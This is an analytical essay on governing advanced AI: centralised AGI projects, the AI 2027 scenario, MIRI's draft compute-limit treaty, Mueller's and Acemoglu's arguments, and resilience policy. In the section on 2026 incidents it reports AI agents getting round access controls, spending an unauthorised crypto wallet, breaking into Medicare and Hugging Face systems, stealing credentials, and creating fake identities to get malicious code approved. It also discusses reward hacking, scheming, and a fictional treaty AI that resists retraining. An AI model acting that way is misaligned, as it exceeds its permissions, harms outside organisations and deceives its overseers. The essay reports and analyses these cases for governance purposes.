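He leaves the new safeguards largely unspecified. Congress would probably be involved because the project would cost trillions of dollars, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials. Neither Congress nor the vice-president knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into checks and balances for an AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, has since addressed part of this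 gap by proposing four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

Other countries would fall into two groups. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help build superintelligence, under something like the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. A wider group, including some non-democracies, would receive peaceful benefits and a promise that the allies would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own projects. If the allies broke the promise, the wider group would have little recourse, because it would have agreed not to build the only thing that could deter an attack.

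*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The case for such a project rests only partly on fear of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner writes that the need to stop Chinese spies from stealing the models is, in some sense, enough on its own to require a government project, and this argument for centralisation does not depend on extinction risk.

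### A committee in charge: the endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) tells a detailed story about how such a project might come about. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival by two months. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to decide whether OpenBrain should carry on. In the "race" ending, it does, and humans lose control. In the more hopeful "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the researchers gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 off.

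OpenBrain loses some of its lead by slowing down. To protect the rest, the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The competitors' chief executives accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

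The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All members must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. They can also read everyone's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

These rules protect the members from one another but give the public much less protection. Before the 2028 election, the committee argues about who may use its AI for campaign advice. It settles on equal access for both main parties, partly out of idealism and partly because members fear a whistleblower. The fairness of the election therefore depends on the committee. Voters could replace the president, but they have no similar way to remove the executives.

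The slowdown doesn't end the race with China either. Chinese leaders fear that OpenBrain's computing advantage will become insurmountable and consider going to war. The two countries make peace only after their AIs negotiate a treaty, with the Chinese model secretly bargaining against its own government. Both sides then start to replace their chips with new ones that run only a jointly designed AI. This AI's duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it, so humans cannot remove it as enforcer.

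Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this ending and disagree with many of the choices in it. They wrote it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point. It is a guess, although about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over a hundred people informed the scenario. They guess that even if things go fairly well, a very small group will end up in charge.

### A ban that applies to everyone

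The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty. It would stop AI progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might quickly design something far more capable. People could keep using existing models.

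The treaty sorts the training of new models by the amount of computing it needs:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. *AI 2027* estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit.

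To prevent secret training, governments would have 120 days to find and start monitoring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips. Sixteen H100s can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a modest model, but training a banned one would take impractically long.

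Limits on computing would soon stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and anyone could train it without permission. Officials could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong and perhaps impossible.

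They therefore also restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. If the treaty's technical body prohibits a line of research outright, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

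The treaty goes this far because it is meant to prevent superintelligence completely. A regulator who only wanted to make superintelligence less likely could cap the largest training runs and accept some progress. Scher and colleagues can't accept that, because they believe one success anywhere could kill everyone. They therefore propose restricting research as well, even though they call doing so "normally a bad idea".

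An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. They would have to agree on every new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could admit other countries to the council but wouldn't have to. Amendments would take effect when the council agreed on them, and treaty members outside the council could only make suggestions. If a university in Brazil wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would have to be there in person and approve it in writing.

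The rules are less strict for the two countries in charge. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to catch the other cheating.

Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to sabotage or air strikes against data centres. The treaty calls these last measures "Protective Actions". It allows them only as a last resort, requires a public explanation and forbids seizing territory. Members promise not to retaliate. A single country may act on credible evidence, and the council reviews the action for compliance. But since the council works by consensus, it could hardly condemn a strike by one of its members.

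A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, so leaving would not restore its freedom to build. It could also still face military action. The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after years of successful alignment research, but the council would decide.

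*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes preventing systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, while encouraging powerful tools that lack at least one of these. It would put hard caps on the computing used both to train AI and to run it, and make the developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm. National governments could begin with oversight and liability before they had a treaty. This would leave courts and legislatures in charge for longer, but one country's law couldn't stop a developer in another.

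### One Western project or several?

People who expect somebody to build AGI anyway face a narrower choice. Western governments could merge the leading companies into one project, or supervise several projects. The main considerations are the race to build AGI, the security of the models and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race among Western companies. Aschenbrenner points out that they might want to "spend some of our lead" over China on safety, which no company will do alone if its competitors keep going. But the race between countries could get worse. A government that sees its rival pool all its chips and researchers may conclude that it is about to lose permanently, as China's leaders do in *AI 2027*. It could respond by pooling its own, neglecting safety or attacking. Whether a merger slows AI development overall depends on whether the merged project uses its lead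 to be careful or to win.

Merging projects also has both advantages and drawbacks for security. One site is easier to guard than five, and a government can offer protection against foreign spies that no company could afford. But a single theft or act of sabotage would then affect all of the work. Governments can also protect and inspect sites without merging them. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the plants have many owners.

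The effect on power is clearer. With several projects, a company that tried to use its AI against the public would face others with similar AI. Its customers could leave, and employees who objected could take their knowledge to a competitor. If the projects merged, whoever controlled one committee would control all of that AI. But competition is a fragile safeguard, because if AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months might become overwhelming. The leading company would then hold the same monopoly as a merged project, with even less public control.

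On balance, the arguments about racing and security support close government supervision more than a merger. Under supervision, the government could set shared security standards and have the power to order all the companies to slow down together. A merger would certainly reduce competition, and it might not improve safety any more than supervision would. This judgement would change if the companies proved unable to maintain adequate security, or if one of them were about to pull far ahead of the others.

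### Which power is easier to abuse?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the treaty's measures, including the monitoring of data centres and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Under the treaty, they argue, no such system would exist. Aschenbrenner thinks somebody will build superintelligence regardless, so the only real choice is between a constitutional government and someone worse.

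A veto can be abused in fewer ways than control of a superintelligence. A council that can only forbid could hold back another country's economy or jail its scientists, but it couldn't use superintelligence to run a surveillance state or an army of drones. A veto is also easier to share, because two governments can each hold one and limit the other, while an AI carrying out a plan needs a single set of orders. The committee in *AI 2027* tries to share command, but its members still have to rely on reading each other's logs.

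A ban can still give its enforcers great power. MIRI's treaty would let inspectors fit chips with a remote switch, so that the council could disable them if it couldn't verify that a country was complying. By then the country might depend on those chips for its hospitals and banks, and the council could threaten a shutdown to win concessions in disputes unrelated to superintelligence. Military action against data centres could be abused in the same way, because outsiders would find it hard to check secret evidence that a country was close to building superintelligence.

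The power to block AI development can also become the power to pursue it with little competition. Suppose the United States and China had enforced the ban for ten years, and every other country had given up its large unmonitored clusters. If one of the two then broke the agreement, it would have only one serious competitor, and if they broke it together, they would have none. Scher and colleagues worry about such a "breakout". They mention stronger protections, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. They say the treaty might end in a "globally-monitored AI development project", which would look much like MAGIC.

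A ban is less open to abuse than a monopoly as long as it remains a ban. But it would also deny people the benefits of AGI, which a monopoly might provide. People who expect AGI to cure major diseases soon will consider this a heavy loss, but it won't matter to those who think AGI would probably kill them.

### Lessons from other international bodies

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used lessons from trade and environmental agreements to assess putting AI under a single global institution. They found that political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of getting strict rules widely accepted count against it. Countries' ability to shop around for a more favourable forum and how well policies fit together could count either way. MIRI's treaty is detailed enough to be assessed on all six considerations.

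| Consideration | Historical example | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | The World Trade Organization is so strong that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures | The council controls access to AI chips, so few countries could ignore it |
| Efficiency and participation | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain poorer countries | There is one body, and council members pay for it, but other countries have little say |
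| Slowness and brittleness | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | The technical body's head can change limits at once for 30 days, but lasting changes need both powers |
| Breadth or depth | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join | The rules are strict and the drafters want every country to join |
| Forum shopping | Campaigners got a ban on landmines by moving to a new forum | Countries that leave for another forum lose their large chip clusters |
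| Policy coordination | The Montreal Protocol encouraged ozone-friendly gases that heat the climate | Everyone follows the same limits, but most other problems with AI fall outside them |

Slow negotiations would be a serious problem for the treaty. If they took as long as those over the Kyoto Protocol, and training kept getting three times more efficient each year, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of about 177,000 (3¹¹) before the limits applied. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this by starting with smaller steps between the United States and China, and they accept that the political will for the whole treaty doesn't exist yet.

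Cihon and colleagues expect a central body to have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because countries that dislike the rules will stay away. The treaty avoids this choice by putting heavy pressure on countries to join. This might work, but members who joined under threat would have less reason to report violations or to defend the treaty when it came under strain. The treaty would also depend heavily on two governments. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date either, and it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew.

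The Montreal Protocol also shows why a body's mandate matters. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as a precedent for MAGIC because countries agreed to replace the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer with safer ones called HFCs. Cihon and colleagues cite the same switch as a failure of coordination, because HFCs are potent greenhouse gases and no central authority was responsible for reconciling ozone protection with climate goals. A council that focused only on superintelligence could make a similar mistake. For example, it might concentrate AI in a few data centres and consider that a success because they were easy to inspect, even if a handful of companies then controlled access to AI.

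Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might block better ones. They suggest protections such as regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which an agreement lapses unless its members renew it. MIRI's treaty has a review conference every three years, but only the council can change the text. A sunset clause would give the other members a regular chance to refuse renewal. But every developer would also know when the ban might end, and Scher and colleagues believe that a single developer who was ready on that day could kill everyone.

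## Mueller and Acemoglu: two different arguments for separating the problems

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the fear behind MIRI's draft treaty is an illusion that leads governments to regulate the wrong thing. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also wants to separate AI governance from AI safety, but his argument holds even if the danger is real. In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of several outside organisations. The break-ins weakened Mueller's argument much more than Acemoglu's.

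### Three alleged fallacies

Mueller first made his case in a May 2024 white paper, which his research group, the Internet Governance Project (2024), described as the first systematic evaluation of the reasoning behind fears of AGI. The journal version, Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. He argues that predictions of extinction combine three fallacies: unlimited generality, anthropomorphism and omnipotence.

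Unlimited generality is the idea that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence like a human's and apply it to any task. Mueller points out that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, and that a computer's superiority at calculation doesn't make it superior at everything else. The range of tasks that one model can do has become much wider since he first wrote. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Acemoglu said that nobody who uses current models could still think they merely produce plausible noise, but that they need "a lot of detailed babysitting". In any case, an AI wouldn't need unlimited generality to be dangerous, since a system that was excellent at breaking into computers and persuading people could do enormous harm even if it was poor at everything else.

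Mueller uses "anthropomorphism" to mean crediting machines with human-like goals, desires and a wish to survive. People inherited that wish from ancestors who needed it, and a computer program has no such history. In his view, an AI always works towards a goal that people gave it, and if it seems to disobey, they specified the goal badly. His example is a program that learned to circle the course in a boat-racing game because this scored more points than winning the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Mueller compares it to a company obeying the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose. A programmer can fix the problem by changing the reward, just as a regulator can rewrite the rule.

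But the usual argument for existential risk, that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself, doesn't depend on machines having desires. A chess program feels no fear, but it guards its queen because losing the queen would make it less likely to win. Mueller's comparison with regulation is also less reassuring than it looks, because regulators can take years to notice a loophole, and a company can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

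Omnipotence is the assumption that a machine will gain power over people if it calculates better than they do. Mueller replies that an AI would need electricity, hardware and some physical means of maintaining itself, none of which a data centre can provide without human help. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI takes over the world through intelligence alone, but it is weaker against an AI that gets people to act for it by paying or deceiving them.

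All three objections concern an AI that pursues its own goals. They barely apply to the other route to disaster that Swoboda and colleagues describe, in which people use AI to design something like a pathogen. Terrorists already have human motives, and Bostrom's case for intensive policing was about people like them. Even if Mueller is right about all three fallacies, part of the argument for central control still holds.

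### Who decides the weather?

Mueller thinks the illusion of AGI harms policy in two ways. It shifts responsibility from people to machines, because officials who worry about what an AI might want are less likely to ask who built it, who chose to use it and who profits. It also leads officials to treat very different applications as one thing, so a program that reads X-rays and one that guides missiles seem to need the same rules because both are called "AI".

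His example of an AI that controls the weather shows why he puts governance before alignment. Suppose the system does exactly what its operator tells it to. A farmer wants rain in the second week of July, a nearby hotel owner wants sun, and a village downstream fears a flood. No engineer can align the system with all of them. Somebody first has to decide who may ask for rain, how to ration it and whether the hotel gets compensation. If the farmer's rain comes from clouds that would otherwise have watered fields across a border, two governments have to settle the matter. An engineer who ignored these questions would still be answering them by default, because the system would serve whoever gave it instructions.

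Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, in which states answered a question of this kind without waiting for a machine that could control the weather or a theory of how to align it.

Mueller's example works less well for extinction. The farmer, the hotel owner and the villagers want different weather in July, but none of them wants a permanent drought. Almost everybody agrees that AI shouldn't kill humanity, so engineers can work on preventing that without first settling whose other wishes count. An agreement on rainfall also achieves little if the system doesn't follow it. The example shows that alignment can't replace a political decision, but not that the political decision must always come first.

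Mueller concludes that governments should regulate the applications of AI sector by sector, using the laws and institutions each sector already has. Copyright law would apply to developers who copy books and pictures to train their models, and drug regulators and doctors would deal with AI in medicine. These institutions have expertise in their subject, people already know how to appeal against them, and a bad decision by one doesn't bind the others.

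Mueller laid the basis for this rule in an earlier paper, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), where he rejects "AI" as a name for anything that governments could usefully regulate. He argues that what people call AI is a worldwide combination of computing devices, networks, data and software, and that its supposedly new problems have come up repeatedly in the history of computing. To govern AI as a whole, a government would need control over chips, cloud companies, data and software, which amounts to governing nearly all computing. He thinks many proposals to do this are either unworkable or require "extraordinary centralizations of power".

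MIRI's treaty fits that description closely, since it would require monitoring chips, tracking researchers and restricting what they may publish. The Internet Governance Project (2026) repeated an earlier warning that a pause in AI development, if it worked at all, would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. It also noted that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, which preserved the government's ability to spy on them.

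The encryption case is good evidence that security fears can produce sweeping controls over ordinary technology. But nobody thought encryption would end humanity, so governments evidently don't need the existential-risk frame to impose such controls. The frame doesn't always lead to them either. Someone who fears AGI may propose that developers report accidents or pay for the harm they cause, and neither measure needs worldwide surveillance. Mueller's charge of authoritarianism is fair against attempts at complete prevention, but much less fair against these milder policies.

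### The agents of 2026

Mueller also claims that reward hacking and scheming (pursuing an aim while hiding it from human overseers) have not appeared in AI systems that developers have put into regular use. Events have since tested this claim.

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, models that do tasks on a computer largely on their own, disregarded instructions or did things their developers had not authorised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting round the controls that had blocked it. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment to complete its task. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, then the conclusion that the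 funds were "effectively abandoned".

In Australia the incidents became a political matter. On 18 June an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government told reporters that the model reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the model accessed only aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government had evidence of access to personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking.

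Such behaviour also occurs outside boat-racing games. Strictly speaking, the Medicare breach doesn't contradict Mueller, because the model was not serving customers at the time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) recounts that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training and evaluation activity. But the server the model broke into was real, and separating testing from production offers little protection if a model under test can reach systems outside the test.

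There is also evidence from ordinary use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR took 24 of the cases from public documents and believes that most of these happened during real use. Of all 44, 25 involved some deception as well as actions beyond what the user wanted. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 conversations that users had shared on the social network X, in which researchers counted 698 credible cases of scheming or something close to it. People are more likely to share a conversation in which something strange happened, so that figure is a poor guide to how common scheming is. But Mueller claimed that scheming had not appeared at all, and a few sound cases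 are enough to refute that. He published before most of the known incidents, so the claim may have been easier to defend in 2025, but it can't support a policy now.

The largest incident came in July, when several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that roughly 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during the incident. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes in her October article, suspects that reward hacking was partly to blame. If the program that scores a model's work in training doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes the model more likely to cheat again.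 In the hospital bed case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct, which shows how this could happen.

Mueller could reply that people caused all of this, and he would be partly right. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. In *AI Governance*, Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) report that Professor David Hoffman regards the Hugging Face breach as a failure of governance. A vendor's proxy, meant to isolate the test, gave the model a route to the open internet. People chose that vendor, set those tasks and built those graders, and a headline about a "rogue" agent draws attention away from them. But careless testing is only part of the explanation, because a well-aligned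 model wouldn't have used that route to steal credentials.

Mueller expects people to notice misbehaviour and correct it, which happened only in part. OpenAI did make corrections, cutting off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation and extending its monitoring. But its staff learned of the July breakout only when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it, a company engineer said in a talk reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

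OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, which Albanese called "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had found the breach in mid-August, so for about 58 days it didn't know, and for about 26 days it knew and didn't tell the Australian government. Better monitoring might have shortened the 58 days, and a legal duty to report might have shortened the 26. Australia was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public inbox, and Services Australia, the agency responsible, took another 12 days to ask the company for details, a delay that no improvement to the model would have fixed.

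### How much power did the agents have?

Most of Mueller's doubts about omnipotence still hold after the incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached outside networks, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that they did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. Their parameters stayed on the company's own computers, where its staff could presumably switch the agents off. METR thinks that setting up a rogue copy that could survive a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities it has observed in agents. However, METR began its catalogue for a report on February and March 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. It also warns that companies may have missed or not reported worse incidents.

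Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show how an AI might get round its lack of a body. The institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. Mueller is right that an AI depends on people to do things in the physical world, but this dependence is a safeguard only as long as people can tell what they are helping with.

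These incidents are smaller failures of the kind that the five-step argument for central control assumes would not come before the fatal one. In another essay, the Foundation for American Innovation compares them to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that infected a tenth of the machines on the internet in 1988 and led government and industry to prepare for deliberate attacks. The foundation thinks society should expect and even welcome such accidents. Its view is close to that of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who want policy to build resilience. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that every failure will leave time to learn. Learning also depends on the people who need the lesson hearing about it, which took 84 days in Australia's case.

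### Acemoglu's Corporation X

Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how political and economic institutions form and affect prosperity. That August, Acemoglu (2024) argued in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* that the debate paid too much attention to how a superintelligent AI might behave and too little to who controls the technology. He began with the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where an attacker used a car as a weapon. The car did what its driver wanted, so safety research on cars would not have helped.

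Acemoglu's main argument is a thought experiment about the period just before AGI. Let T be the date on which someone invents AGI or, if it comes sooner, the date on which AI systems begin to act on their own. Until T, by definition, people control the most capable AI. A year before T, that AI will already be very powerful because it is nearly AGI. He calls the people in charge of it Corporation X, though they might be a government or a group of companies. He argues that they could use their AI to destroy democracy if they wanted to. Built-in safeguards against malicious use wouldn't stop them, since the company that installs safeguards can also remove them.

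Even if Corporation X meant no harm, it might make its shareholders so rich that inequality undermined democracy. Acemoglu concludes that society needs much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and stronger democratic and civic action to hold governments that control AI to account. He calls this task "quite separate and distinct" from aligning AI with human objectives.

The argument is weakest for the year before T, where it depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that we could measure an AI's capability as a single number. If that number doubled once in the final year, Corporation X would begin the year with half the capability of AGI. If it doubled every month, the company would begin with 1/4,096 of that capability (2¹² = 4,096) and would have very little time to use anything stronger before T.

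But Acemoglu's argument doesn't really depend on that year. If alignment succeeds, an AGI will still obey Corporation X after T, and the company will be more powerful than before. The company would lose control of the AI only if alignment failed, and that would not be an improvement.

The events of 2026 blur his date T. OpenAI's agents acted without permission, and in that sense they acted on their own, yet the company could still correct them and cut off their access. There may be no single day on which control passes from people to machines. During a long transition, a company could have enough control over its AI to misuse it and too little to prevent accidents. People would then face both dangers at once:

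| | The owner answers to the public | The owner answers to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI reliably obeys** | People can argue about how to use it and change their minds | The owner can use it against everyone else |
| **The AI doesn't reliably obey** | The public can demand repairs, if there is still time to make them | The AI may do harm, and nobody can make the owner fix it |

Alignment research moves the world from the bottom row to the top one, but not from the right-hand column to the left. That second move takes things like courts, elections and competition law. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu proposes changes of this sort in his 2026 book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, such as reconsidering how governments tax capital gains and wages, limiting the dominance of large technology companies and giving workers a stronger voice. Tax reform would not have kept an agent out of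 the Medicare portal, and better monitoring of agents would not make their owners more accountable.

In 2024 Acemoglu thought it highly unlikely that AI was on the path to AGI, and he attributed the interest in superintelligence partly to hype that attracts investors. The argument about Corporation X depends on neither opinion. In an earlier article he had gone further and told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" because AI was already doing harm. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, compared this to dismissing the possibility that climate change will cause famine in 2100 because it is already causing hurricanes and wildfires. Alexander's objection is right, and it also applies to Acemoglu's later advice to pay more attention to immediate risks, insofar as he means less attention to AGI. Someone who believes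 that AGI will probably kill everyone has good reason to reject that order of priorities, but that belief doesn't justify ignoring Corporation X.

If researchers found conclusive evidence that an AGI would pursue its own goals and could overpower humanity, Mueller would have to give up his claim that the danger is an illusion. He would also lose his main reason for thinking that existing regulators are enough, since none of them is responsible for preventing extinction. He could keep the weather example and the point that people remain responsible for what they build. Acemoglu could accept the evidence and keep his conclusion, because a company that solved the technical problem would still be accountable to nobody. His argument becomes more urgent if AGI is close.

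This is a good reason to treat safety and governance as different problems, but it does not by itself justify working on them separately, because a method that makes AI more obedient may also make a power grab easier.

Acemoglu's argument doesn't support dispersing control either. The objection to merging the Western AGI projects relied partly on rival companies restraining one another. Acemoglu rejects that idea and suggests that competition between Corporation X and a Corporation Y might make both more ruthless. His only evidence that companies harm democracy without meaning to is social media, and he gives no evidence that a second company makes matters worse. But two companies that compete for customers can still lobby together against a law that would restrain both, so competition can't replace the institutions he wants. Those institutions would have to be strong enough to overrule very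 rich companies, and Mueller would worry about what else a government might do with that power.

### One model, many sectors

Mueller's rule works best when an application has an obvious regulator. If a hospital uses AI to read X-rays, the medical regulator can compare its diagnoses with those of doctors and withdraw approval if patients suffer. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the same model also writes legal contracts. Similarly, a court doesn't need a theory of AGI to review the criteria the housing authority's computer uses to rank applicants.

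The Medicare breach did not belong to a sector in this way. The model was researching healthcare costs, but it was not a medical product, and no doctor or patient was using it. A rule for applications would not have covered the breach, because it happened in training or testing, before there was an application to regulate. Services Australia took the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency.

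A defender of Mueller's approach could say that this is what should happen. Laws against breaking into computers apply in every sector and don't mention AI. But such laws often require that a person intended the break-in, and OpenAI's staff did not know about it for two months. Legislators could close that gap by making developers liable for what their agents do, without setting up an AI agency. Liability only works if the victim finds out, however, and much of what happened in 2026 would have stayed secret if OpenAI had not disclosed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

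Shared models also make faults harder to see. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in every million uses, and each of 20 sectors uses it three million times a month. Each regulator would hear of about three errors a month and might well attribute them to local mistakes. Someone who collected the reports from all the sectors would see about 60 a month and suspect the model. Fixing it would then require the developer's help, because a hospital or a bank can stop using a model but usually can't retrain it. If the medical and banking regulators demanded incompatible changes, the developer would have to choose between them or maintain separate versions.

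Agents make this worse because one agent may book a flight, pay for it and send a medical certificate to the airline. *AI Agents Are Changing the Rules* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) criticises policymakers for treating AI as another category of software application, like social media, even though agents change who acts on the internet. Mueller's own account of the digital ecosystem has a similar implication. If AI is inseparable from the chips, networks and software that everyone shares, regulators who look only at finished applications will miss faults in the shared parts.

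Some common oversight therefore seems necessary, but it needn't include the power to license models. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in aviation, rail, shipping and road transport, but it can't ground an aircraft type or fine an airline, and other agencies write the rules. A similar body for AI could collect reports of serious incidents, question developers and publish its findings, while sector regulators continued to decide how hospitals and banks may use the models. Hoffman would go further and have outsiders oversee the tests that developers run on frontier models.

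Mueller's warning about central power would still apply to such a body if its mandate kept growing. Legislators could limit the mandate to the few companies that train the most capable models and to incidents above a certain severity. An investigator with those powers could have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach in August, but it could not have told Australia anything in June or July because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

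## AI as normal technology: resilience against nonproliferation

Mueller dismisses AGI as an illusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence that people can't control, but they ask what governments should do in case they are wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI.

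"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and will change the economy over decades, because companies have to turn each new ability into products and then reorganise their work around them. The paper also calls electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. It leaves military AI out of the analysis.

### Opposite defences

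According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a defence against superintelligence can make society more vulnerable to people who misuse AI, and vice versa. Governments trying to contain a superintelligence would want very few organisations to have powerful AI, and would watch those few closely. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for terrorism or cyberwarfare, to undermine democracy, or to make money in ways that increase inequality. They want to counter those dangers by stopping power from concentrating, which often means making powerful AI more widely available.

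Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, show the conflict between resilience and nonproliferation most clearly. A hospital's security staff could use one to search their own network for flaws without depending on a large company. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could switch off every copy.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between resilience and nonproliferation will help. A law that licensed ten companies, for example, might concentrate the market and still leave too many developers for a superintelligence to be contained.

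Nonproliferation policies include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not enforce them for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states and rich companies can easily afford the training, and the cost keeps falling. The falling cost is also why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research.

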